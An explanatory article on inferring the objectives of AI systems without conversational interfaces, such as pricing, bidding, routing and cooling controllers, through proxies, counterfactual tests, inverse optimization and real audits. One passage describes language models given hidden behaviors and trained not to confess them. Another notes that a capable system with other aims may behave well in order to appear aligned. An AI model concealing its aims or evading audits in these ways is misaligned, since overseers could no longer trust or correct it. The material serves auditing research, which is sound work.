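# Detecting misaligned objectives in AI systems that have no conversational interface

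## What changes when a system cannot be questioned

Many AI systems work without language. They bid for advertising space, set prices in online shops, assign parcels to delivery vans, or run the fans in a server room. Each takes in data and outputs a number or an instruction to a machine, and none can explain itself. The people responsible for such a system still need to know whether it pursues its intended objective or something else. They may also need to know whether it has learned strategic behavior that nobody designed, such as keeping prices high alongside a rival's software. An investigator can begin by asking a chatbot about its objective, but has to infer the objective of these systems from what they do.

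### Four systems and the terms they need

When a person types a search or opens a web page, an auction settles which ads appear, and software now places many of the bids. According to Google's *About Smart Bidding*, the advertiser picks a goal, such as as many sales as a fixed budget will buy, and the software sets a new bid in every auction, using signals such as the person's device, location and time of day. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024), a survey from Google, points out that the software also adjusts to the competition, so one advertiser's bids depend partly on everyone else's. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) notes that the true economic value of an ad is hard to determine beyond crude stand-ins. The software therefore works toward a proxy, the measurable quantity that people build or train a system to optimize, which here is recorded sales rather than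 the profit the advertiser wants.

A pricing algorithm changes a shop's prices in response to factors such as costs, demand or rivals' prices. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon used one, code-named Project Nessie, to find products whose prices other shopping sites would raise if Amazon did (Fortune, 2023). The FTC says Amazon kept the higher price when they followed, and puts the excess profit at more than $1 billion. Amazon replied that the agency "grossly mischaracterizes" an old tool.

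Judging whether a price is high requires a benchmark. At the competitive price, or Nash price, no seller can earn more today by changing its own price while the others hold theirs. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the shops would charge. Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing, and the number of units each sells is 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. At a price of 4, each shop earns 32 and neither gains by moving alone, so 4 is the competitive price. At 6, the monopoly price, each earns 36. But a shop that drops to 4.50 while its rival stays at 6 earns 40.50, and the rival's profit falls to 27. High prices are therefore hard to maintain unless something deters sellers from undercutting. Collusion means that prices stay above the competitive level because a seller who undercuts would be punished.

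A route planner assigns deliveries to vehicles and puts the stops in order. UPS has run one, called ORION, since 2012, and at one count it covered more than 66,000 routes. Google's *Cost model*, part of the documentation for a similar service, describes how customers can set a cost for hours on the road and a penalty for leaving each shipment undelivered. The planner skips a shipment when delivering it would cost more than the penalty. Google's *Example* gives a plan with a total cost of 57.44, made up of 33.53 for distance, 18.91 for time and 5 for a skipped shipment. A reader can infer from this plan, without questioning the planner, that delivering the skipped shipment would have added more than 5 to the other costs, unless some other constraint ruled it out.

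*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that runs the air-cooling units of a commercial data center. It receives about 80 readings every two to five minutes. In a room with 11 units, it sets a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit, 22 values in all. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, it cut the cooling system's energy use by 14 to 21% without breaking a safety limit.

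That controller was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward, a numerical score, over time. Training produces a policy, the rule that turns what the system observes into an action. Switching learning off freezes the policy. In the data center, the reward was a constant minus four weighted penalties for fan speed (cubed, since a fan's power use grows with the cube of its speed), open water valves, aisle temperatures close to or above the safety limit, and warm air leaving the cooling units. People chose those weights, and a smaller weight on temperature could have produced a controller that used less energy but let the servers run hotter. Trial and error on live equipment is risky, so Zhan and colleagues trained on records of past operation, while Meta (2024) trained its own cooling agent in a simulator.

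Many experiments on pricing use a simpler form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every pair of situation s and action a. The entry estimates how much reward will follow in total, with later reward counting for less, if the program takes action a now and its best-rated actions afterward. After each step the program nudges the entry toward what it has just experienced:

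Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. α sets how fast new experience overrides old, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry in the table, and occasionally tries another at random. Even if the program has learned to punish a rival's price cuts, an auditor who opens the table will find only numbers, with no written statement of that strategy.

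### How much answers are worth

Evaluators of language models, the systems behind chatbots, have methods that depend on words. They ask the model what it is trying to do, and they read the reasoning that many models write out before answering. They also interview a model over many turns, changing the scenario as they go, or write the first few words of its reply and see how it continues. None of these methods work on a bidding program, because it returns a bid whatever the input.

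Being unable to question a system is a smaller loss than it looks. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models often admitted to the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them further until they rarely did. Another AI model then investigated each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten was right in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, in which a helper model writes many text fragments for the tested model to continue, raised the figure to 58.0%.

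The investigator reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding through chat alone, without a confession, because these behaviors show up in ordinary replies. Confessions could also be false. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to push them toward honesty, the success rate fell to 22.3%, and the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have. The hidden behaviors were also implanted deliberately, and such behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, so even 35.5% could overstate how well asking works. Language-model agents that set prices give a similar reason to doubt what models say, since their written plans do not always match the prices they go on to charge.

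### Choices in place of answers

When testers cannot question a system, they have only the record of its choices, but they can make that record more informative by running counterfactual tests. In a counterfactual test, the tester puts the system in a situation, notes what it does, then changes one circumstance and compares its behavior.

Students of animal behavior have always had to work without questioning their subjects. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed studying algorithms in a similar way, partly because companies often keep their code and training data secret, so outsiders can see only inputs and outputs. They argued that even an analyst who has the code may fail to predict the output, because a system can behave in new ways once it interacts with the world and other machines. Rahwan told Quanta Magazine (2019) that he likes the word "behavior"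 because it emphasizes what an observer can see. The comparison with animals has limits, however. An essay in Nautilus warned that the behavior of machines may be "qualitatively different—even alien", which is a good reason not to read fear or guile into a series of prices.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators of today's AI agents should observe what an agent does, perturb its surroundings and interpret the difference. They write mostly about agents built on language models but include reinforcement-learning agents, and two of their examples come from machine control. Seyde and colleagues (2021) restricted a controller to full on or full off, and it matched conventional controllers on the standard benchmarks. That style of control can do damage on real hardware, but the benchmark scores don't reflect this risk. Raffin and colleagues (2023) compared learned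 walking policies with a minimal oscillator that repeats a rhythm without using sensor data. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks, and it kept working when noisy sensors made the learned policies perform much worse.

Cherep and colleagues frame the problem as one of identification. Let M be a score and φ a property of interest, such as robustness or the strategy behind the actions. If two policies can earn the same M but differ in φ, then M does not identify φ, however precisely anyone measures it. A behavioral test has to add a measurement that differs whenever φ differs. They argue that even a good reward does not remove this need, because a reward can shape behavior in training without revealing how the behavior comes about or whether it will persist when the surroundings change.

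Watching a system for longer may not help an auditor, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its present patients. Treatment A succeeds in 40% of them and treatment B in 60%. Doctors want to use the AI for people who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The AI might have learned either of two models of the disease, which agree on everything in the existing records. Under one model, B would succeed in 80% of the new patients and A in 20%, while under the other, A would succeed in 80% and B in 40%. An observer therefore cannot tell from more records of the same kind which treatment the AI will choose.

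The limit is partial. If the new circumstance has already occurred often enough by chance, the records may rule out some choices. The proof also assumes an AI that always takes the action that best serves its objective, which real systems do only approximately. The limit still explains why testers create a new circumstance instead of waiting for it to occur.

### What "objective" means for a system with no stated aims

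A cooling controller cannot state its objective, and it probably has no desires. The usual way to define an objective for such a system comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps them predict its behavior. In this sense, a system's objective is a compact description that predicts its choices, including those in situations where nobody has yet observed it.

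MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the idea into a number. Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. The analyst proposes a goal, getting the cheese, and works out how a mouse with that goal would move at every level of competence from random to perfect, assuming as little else as possible. The analyst then keeps the level that best predicts the real mouse and asks how much better it predicts than a coin flip would:

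score = average of [ log(predicted probability of the move the mouse made) − log(1/2) ]

A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a two-way choice. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how well the goal predicts behavior, regardless of whether the mouse reaches the cheese.

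Any behavior maximizes some goal if the goal can be "do exactly what the system did". MacDermott and colleagues rule this out by defining goals over outcomes and excluding the system's own actions. Another option is to penalize complicated goals. The description of a goal has to be compact because a long enough list of past choices would fit the system's behavior perfectly without predicting what it will do next.

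An agent's score also fell as its task got easier, even when the agent performed perfectly. Doing well is poor evidence of a goal if nearly any policy would do well. Testers can therefore learn more from situations in which the candidate objectives call for different actions.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, either from behavior or from inside the model. Dennett's view is similar. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarizes it as the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. This is mostly not a problem for an auditor, since a rule that predicts which parcels a planner will leave behind is useful whether or not the planner objectively has a goal. But it does matter when the analyst chooses which outcomes to measure, because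 a system steering toward an outcome left off the list will look aimless.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behavior becomes weaker evidence of alignment as capability grows, because a system with other aims may find it useful to behave well. A fan controller is unlikely to deceive anyone deliberately, but it can still appear aligned if its objective and the intended one lead to the same fan speeds in normal weather.

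### Three different faults

In goal misspecification, the proxy differs from the intended objective, so optimizing the proxy does harm. The Russian technology company Yandex warns users of its route planner never to set the cost per hour or per kilometer to zero, "otherwise, the routes will be chaotic". The planner minimizes total cost, so if distance is free, a planner that follows its settings correctly has no basis for choosing a direct route over one that wanders all over the city. An auditor can sometimes find this fault by reading the settings, provided somebody has written down what the planner was for.

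Goal misgeneralization is harder to spot because the reward was right, but the system learned a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. If the mouse is always trained with the cheese on the left, "get the cheese" and "go left" earn the same reward, so no training score can distinguish them. The two goals lead to different behavior once the cheese is on the right. Something similar happened with a video-game agent that learned to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin it was supposed to collect.

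Emergent strategic behavior is conduct that takes account of how others will react and that nobody programmed. Rahwan and colleagues describe a trading agent that is trained to maximize long-term profit and learns peculiar short-term strategies from how the market responds to its trades. Another example would be two Q-learning programs that drifted up from a price of 4 to a price of 6 after each learned that cutting its price leads the other to cut too. Project Nessie would not qualify, even if the FTC's allegations are all true, because the FTC alleges that people at Amazon designed the strategy. The problem can also lie in how programs interact rather than in any one of them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithmic Pricing in the Spotlight* reports a study in which pricing algorithms with seemingly benign aims led to higher prices specifically when other sellers used more sophisticated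 algorithms, so an audit that ran the benign algorithm by itself would have found nothing wrong.

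## Stating the intended objective and securing access

Before testing anything, an auditor should write down the intended objective, the proxy, and an observation that would show the two diverging. For example, an advertiser may want profit but use bidding software that maximizes the number of sales. Before advertising costs, the shop earns $2 on each mug and $8 on each kettle. With a $100 budget, the software can win either 50 mug sales at an advertising cost of $2 each or 20 kettle sales at $5 each. It chooses the mugs because 50 is the higher count, and the advertiser makes no profit. The kettles would have made $60. In this case, the auditor should write down that a week in which sales rise while profit falls would show the divergence.

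The auditor should commit to that observation in advance, because people can explain away almost any result once they have seen it. Writing it down also makes clear which records to request. In this case the auditor needs the profit on each product, which the bidding software may never have received, because the sales count is no use by itself.

### Three ways a proxy can fail

In 2022 the machine-learning researchers Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt sorted faulty proxies into three kinds. The simplest kind measures the right things but weights them wrongly. For example, a call center may score its staff on speed and solved problems, but weight speed so heavily that they hurry callers off the line. A route planner has this fault if the penalty for skipping a shipment is $5 but skipping it would make the customer cancel a $500 contract.

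A proxy can also measure the wrong quantity. A school that wants children to read more may count the books they borrow, but some children will return them unopened. The advertiser's sales count has the same fault. So does the score of a simulated traffic controller that was rewarded for average speed when drivers cared about journey time.

The proxy may also cover too small an area or too short a time. A thermostat in the hallway can keep the hallway comfortable while the bedroom is too cold. A dispatch system that minimizes today's driving may leave every van far from tomorrow's orders.

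The auditor needs different evidence for each of these faults. Wrong weights produce bad tradeoffs between things the company already measures, so its existing records may be enough to find them. Detecting a wrong quantity requires a separate measurement of what people want. Detecting too narrow a scope requires checking what the objective leaves out, such as by taking a reading in the bedroom or finding out where the vans are the next morning.

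### A health score that predicted cost

One of the clearest audits of a proxy is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. American hospitals run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to score patients and identify those who need help most. The paper cites industry estimates that such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The intended objective of the tool it studied was to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The proxy was each patient's total medical cost in the coming year.

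The researchers worked with a large hospital that used the software, and obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the program, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. The researchers also knew the software's inputs and what it predicted, and they could look up each patient's later bills, diagnoses and laboratory results.

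With all this they could run one check on two different outcomes. Let R be the score and Y an outcome. The score is even-handed about Y if, at every value of R,

average Y of Black patients with score R = average Y of White patients with score R

Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs, but the Black patients were sicker. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses don't fully explain the gap.

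Software that predicts cost well and need badly probably has the wrong target, and the cost data confirmed that this software did. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely reasons such as poor transport, competing demands from work and family, and distrust between patients and doctors. The developers had deliberately left race out of the software's inputs, but this did not help because the bias was in the quantity it predicted.

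To measure the harm, the researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the program rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measured need by the number of chronic conditions, which is itself a proxy because it gives mild and severe illnesses the same weight.

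In a further experiment, the researchers tested the target directly by training three new predictors on the same data in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each predictor placed in roughly the top 3%. "Avoidable" costs here are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
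|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but made the predictor only moderately worse at finding expensive patients. Someone who judged the three predictors by ordinary accuracy could have justified using any of them.

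Doctors helped decide who joined the program, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled as many patients from each band of scores as it did but picked them at random, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing the analysis. The company then repeated it on 3,695,943 patients across the country and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers, unpaid, then worked with the company on a better version for a future release.

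The case is now a standard example in research on biased targets. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits it to examine how a score's inputs, as well as its target, affect which patients it selects. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses it to test a tool called AEquity, which identified the least biased of the three targets from 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available. But AEquity only compares targets that somebody has already thought of and recorded, so it couldn't identify a better target if a hospital kept only its bills.

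### What each level of access allows

Obermeyer and colleagues got their data from a customer of the manufacturer, which is a useful approach when the manufacturer is unwilling to share it. Many auditors start with much less access. The table lists five levels of access. A sandbox is a simulated or isolated setting where an auditor can run a system and change its circumstances.

| Access | Tests it permits | What it costs the company | How it can mislead |
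|---|---|---|---|
| Public outputs, such as posted prices | Tracking behavior over time; comparing sellers or places | Almost nothing | Costs and demand stay hidden, so an innocent cause can look like a bad objective |
| The auditor's own test accounts | Paired experiments, in which two nearly identical inputs go to the live system at the same time | A little artificial traffic | Test accounts may not resemble real customers; random price trials can look like personalized prices |
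| The company's logs | Comparing decisions with later outcomes; estimating how the system trades one cost against another | Staff time, privacy safeguards, some risk to trade secrets | The company decides what to record; situations that never arose are missing |
| Queries to a frozen policy in a sandbox | Counterfactual tests; forcing a price cut and recording how a rival program responds | Engineers must build and maintain a working copy | The simulator may differ from the real market; a frozen copy no longer adapts; the company may supply a different version |
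| Code or network weights | Reading the reward, inputs and settings; retraining with a different target | Expert time and exposure of the product itself | Code alone omits the data that shaped the policy; a person can read little from millions of weights |

A higher level of access does not replace the levels listed above it in the table. A sandbox shows what a policy would do in a situation the auditor invents, while logs show what it did to actual customers. An auditor who has only the sandbox may find a flaw that never matters in practice, or miss one that affects people every day.

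A test of the grocery delivery service Instacart shows the limits of studying a system from outside. James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that Consumer Reports and two other groups asked 437 volunteers to fill identical baskets at the same time, and analyzed 193 of the submissions. About three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, with differences of up to 23%, and basket totals varied by about 7% on average. The volunteers could not tell from their screens why the prices differed. Instacart said it assigned customers to price tests at random and did not use personal data, but either method would produce different prices for the same basket. The assignment records could settle the question, because if assignment was random, customers' personal details should not predict their price group.

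The test had an effect all the same. Instacart stopped offering the technology that let Target and Costco groceries carry several prices at once.

### Reading the code or testing the behavior

In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that regulators prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties and check for those properties by looking "inside the head" of an algorithm, which no court can do with a human seller. He discussed reading the source code and dynamic testing, which means running the program on simulated inputs and watching what it does.

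Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, see problems with both reading a pricing program's code and testing it dynamically. Reading code requires expensive experts and may leak a company's intellectual property. For a deep neural network, the code gives little information about how the program will behave. In dynamic testing, a pricing program takes in so many changing inputs that testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, and those may not resemble the inputs the program meets in use. A seller might also hide the collusive behavior from testers. Hartline and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road, and the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove there are none.

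They propose instead that regulators audit the data a seller's pricing program logs in use. Regulators would run a statistical test of whether the prices could be the seller's own best choices, given some plausible cost of supplying the goods. The test would not require the program's code, and a seller could pass it regardless of what its rivals did.

Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that a seller can evade this approach by behaving as though its costs were higher than they are. In the previous section's example of two shops, a shop sells 18 − 2p units at price p when its rival charges 6. If its goods cost c each, it earns (p − c)(18 − 2p), and its most profitable price is (18 + 2c)/4. With no costs, that price is 4.50, so charging 6 looks suspicious. But if c were 3, the most profitable price would be 6. A regulator who does not know the true cost cannot distinguish a colluding shop from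 an honest one with expensive stock. Hartline and colleagues note that some online marketplaces ask sellers to enter their costs, in which case a regulator could require prices that are competitive for the costs reported.

The objections to reading code apply most to the weights of a large network and less to the parts that people wrote. The reward function and the list of inputs may take up only a page, and they are the proxy itself. Small learned policies are readable too. An auditor with a Q-learning table can trace where each situation leads and draw the result as a strategy graph. Obermeyer and colleagues needed to know that the health software predicted cost, which code or documentation can show. They also needed the hospital's records to find out that this hurt people. An auditor who can get only two things should usually ask for the definition of the reward and a good set of logs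 rather than the weights.

### How auditors get access now

Some companies cooperate voluntarily, as the maker of the health software did after seeing the results. Others agree under legal pressure, as Meta did when it accepted an outside reviewer of its ad delivery to settle a US government lawsuit. Voluntary access is quick to arrange, but the company can choose what to hand over and when to stop.

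The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to some data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies covered include Google, Booking.com, Zalando, Temu and Shein (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so the law applies to ad auctions and large online shops. It does not cover a delivery firm's route planner or a data center's cooling system.

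The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two routes to platform data. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests can ask a platform directly for data that is already public. Researchers at a research organization can apply for non-public data to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Within 80 working days, the regulator should either send the platform a formal request or explain why it cannot, though it may extend the deadline. The project must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU, which includes discrimination and threats to consumer protection. The regulator may require researchers to work in a secure environment from which no data leaves. Platforms can ask for amendments, but commercial considerations are not supposed to be automatic grounds for refusal.

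Some of the data would be valuable for the tests in the table. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of July 1, 2025, lists cost-per-click figures and other measures of advertising prices among the data researchers can request, along with the results of A/B tests, in which a platform tries a change on one group of users and compares them with another. The right covers only data and does not let researchers run a platform's software on their own inputs.

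The route to non-public data has delivered very little so far. It opened on October 29, 2025, and almost eleven months later regulators had not approved a single application, according to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a set of notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. The platforms' catalogs of available data were still superficial, so applicants have to guess what to request. Most applications also go to Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because so many platforms have their European base there. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, it instructs researchers to check first whether public data would be enough. Public data can be hard to get too. In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan from X, the social network, for meeting its duties on transparency and researcher access, and gave it six months to carry out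 the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

A government agency with the power to compel answers can move faster, and can reach companies that the DSA does not cover. On October 28, 2026, the FTC announced that it had ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay (*FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation Inquiry*, FTC, 2026). *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies employing gig workers must hand over the "inputs, tools and procedures" they use to adjust individual workers' pay and customers' prices. The companies have 45 days to respond, so the first answers are due in mid-December, and the FTC can go to federal court if a company refuses.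 The agency can legally run such studies without suspecting anyone of a particular offense, and the orders are not a finding of wrongdoing.

In an earlier attempt in July 2024, the FTC sent similar orders to eight firms, including McKinsey and Accenture, that it believed supplied pricing tools to other businesses. The agency, now under a new chairman, says it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from them. They were the wrong companies to ask, because a vendor can explain what its product can do, but only the business using it has the settings and the resulting prices.

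The FTC also has to decide what would count as a violation. In a policy statement it proposed in August 2026, the FTC said Congress had not given it authority to ban all personalized pricing, though it would act against deceptive or unfair versions. So after finding that two people paid different prices, investigators still need to know what caused the difference and what the company told its customers.

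*FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others* (Durbin, 2026) collects public answers that several of the companies have already given. JetBlue said that demand and seat availability determine its fares. Delta said it has never used a fare product that makes individualized offers based on personal data. Instacart said it pays shoppers according to distance, number of items and expected shopping time. These statements describe what goes into the software, and the FTC can check them against documents. Even if they are accurate, they don't show how the resulting prices and pay differ between people. The health software did not use race either, and exposing the gap required both patients' scores and their medical records.

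## Inferring a logistics or dispatch system's priorities from its decisions

A company's logs record what its route planner decided, and sometimes what it rejected. An auditor can use them to infer how the planner trades one cost against another, even if nobody will disclose the settings. The method, inverse optimization, looks for an objective that would make the planner's decisions the best available, or nearly so. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes it as the reverse of ordinary optimization, which starts with an objective and computes the best decision.

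### Working out the price of lateness

Suppose a delivery company says its planner treats each minute of lateness as equal to 3 km of driving. On Monday the planner picks a 100 km route that arrives 10 minutes late over a 120 km route that arrives on time. On Tuesday it picks a 105 km route that arrives on time over a 100 km route that arrives 10 minutes late.

Let w be the number of kilometers that a minute of lateness counts for, so that a route costs its length plus w times the minutes late. Then:

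Monday: 100 + 10w < 120, so w < 2

Tuesday: 105 < 100 + 10w, so w > 0.5

The planner's choices imply that w is between 0.5 and 2 km per minute, which contradicts the stated policy of 3. At 3 km per minute, Monday's late route would have counted as 130 km, and the planner should have taken the punctual one.

This conclusion depends on the cost formula being complete. If the 120 km route also crossed a toll bridge, and the planner counts the toll as 15 km, Monday's choice implies only that w is less than 3.5, so the stated policy could be true. The auditor therefore needs to know every difference between the routes and whether the planner could have used both.

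For the general problem, let u be the day's circumstances, X(u) the set of possible plans, and c(u, x; θ) the cost of plan x under weights θ. The planner solves:

minimize c(u, x; θ) over all x in X(u)

The auditor has records of circumstances u₁, u₂, … and the plans x₁, x₂, … that the planner chose, and looks for a θ that makes each chosen plan the cheapest. Real records rarely fit any θ perfectly. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, therefore look for the weights that make the total shortfall as small as possible, where the shortfall of decision i is:

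Δᵢ(θ) = c(uᵢ, xᵢ; θ) − the lowest cost of any plan in X(uᵢ) under θ

In the delivery example, the shortfall at w = 3 is 10 km on Monday and zero on Tuesday, while at w = 1 it is zero on both days. An auditor can use the daily shortfalls to tell a planner that departs from its stated policy once a year from one that does so every morning. Economists use a related quantity, regret, to test sellers' prices for collusion.

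The auditor must fix one weight in advance, here by counting each kilometer as 1. Otherwise, setting every weight to zero would make all plans equally good and eliminate the shortfall. A van can visit 20 stops in more than two quintillion orders, too many to compare one by one. Holani and colleagues' algorithm instead starts with trial weights, computes the best route under them, and checks whether that route beats the recorded one. If it does, the algorithm adds that comparison to its list, revises the weights, and repeats the process.

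### When each action affects the next

Sending the nearest van now may leave a suburb without one an hour later, so a dispatch decision that looks wasteful by itself may be sensible over the whole day. Inverse reinforcement learning handles such sequences of decisions by looking for a reward function under which the observed policy earns the most reward over time. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) treats this method as a case of inverse optimization, with the unknown cost or reward attached to each step.

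As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the method also needs a behavioral model, which is an assumption about how a system's actions follow from its reward. The simplest model assumes that the system always takes the best action. A common alternative allows for mistakes:

probability of action a in situation s ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

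Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the action leads to, as in the Q-learning table, and β sets how reliably the system picks better actions. When β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best action. Under this model, a single odd choice does not rule out an objective that explains a thousand other choices.

### Learning the preferences of Amazon's drivers

In 2021 Amazon released records of 6,112 routes that experienced drivers had followed in five American metropolitan areas, and challenged researchers to predict the order of the drivers' stops on 3,072 more. Drivers often depart from the shortest route because they know where parking is easy and which streets are slow. Amazon scored each prediction by how far it differed from the real route, with zero for a perfect match.

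Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023) applied inverse optimization to this data in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*. Amazon divides each city into small zones, and about 85% of the time a driver's next stop was in the same zone as the last. The researchers therefore learned a penalty for traveling between each pair of zones. They started with the straight-line distance, then raised the penalty for links that drivers avoided and lowered it for links they favored.

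A general version of the method scored 0.0535, which would have ranked 11th against the challenge's 48 finalists. The researchers also noticed that drivers tend to finish a group of zones with similar codes before starting another. Adding penalties for breaking such patterns improved the score to 0.0302, which would have ranked second. The model still put about 32% of zones in the wrong position in the sequence, though usually close to the right one.

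Holani and colleagues used the same challenge data to test how much these grouping rules matter. They let the model learn how strongly drivers followed each rule.

| What the model used | Amazon score |
|---|---|
| Distance between zones | 0.0632 |
| Learned costs between pairs of zones | 0.0571 |
| Distance and two learned grouping rules | 0.0573 |
| Learned costs and both rules | 0.0533 |

Without the rules, the model's routes crossed between the larger groups of zones 24 to 32% more often than the drivers did, and further training did not fix this. An auditor using that model might have concluded that drivers dislike certain roads, when they were mainly finishing one neighborhood before starting the next. Inverse optimization can only find priorities that the analyst's formula can express. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues also got worse predictions when they began with equal costs instead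 of distances.

Both projects studied human drivers in order to imitate them. No published audit of a logistics or dispatch system appears to have used inverse optimization or inverse reinforcement learning. The nearest examples concern language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a range of rewards that could explain a model's outputs, then checks how far to trust the result. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the objective a model learned in training, and notes that few people have used inverse reinforcement learning to audit such models after training. One likely obstacle in logistics is that outsiders rarely get a list of the options a planner rejected.

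### What Uber drivers' records reveal

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a study of Uber, shows how much outsiders can learn without that list. It relied on the legal right of people in the UK to obtain the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, requested the data on drivers' behalf. Uber's response for each driver typically contained 40 to 45 files. Together, the responses covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

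The researchers examined what changed after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in the UK in 2023. Before then, Uber kept a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. Afterward, its software set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately. Uber's app stopped showing drivers what passengers paid, but the files included the fares. No trip number linked fares to drivers' payments, so the researchers matched the two by time.

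| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a trip | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, leaving out waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's revenue per driver-hour on trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and compare the years before and after the change. The revenue figures compare January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024 and leave out Uber's other costs.

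Uber's revenue per hour rose 38% while its mean share of each fare stayed the same, because it took a larger percentage of higher fares. For example, if Uber keeps 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare, its mean share is 25%, but it collects £15.50 instead of the £12.50 it would collect at a flat 25%. Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole two-year period around the change, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more.

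Pay also became harder to predict from past trips. A statistical model fitted to 2021 trips explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022. A model fitted to 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay less accurately than guessing the average every time, but one fitted to 2023 trips explained 89% of the variation in 2024. The new system therefore seems to set pay by a fairly regular rule that differs from the old one.

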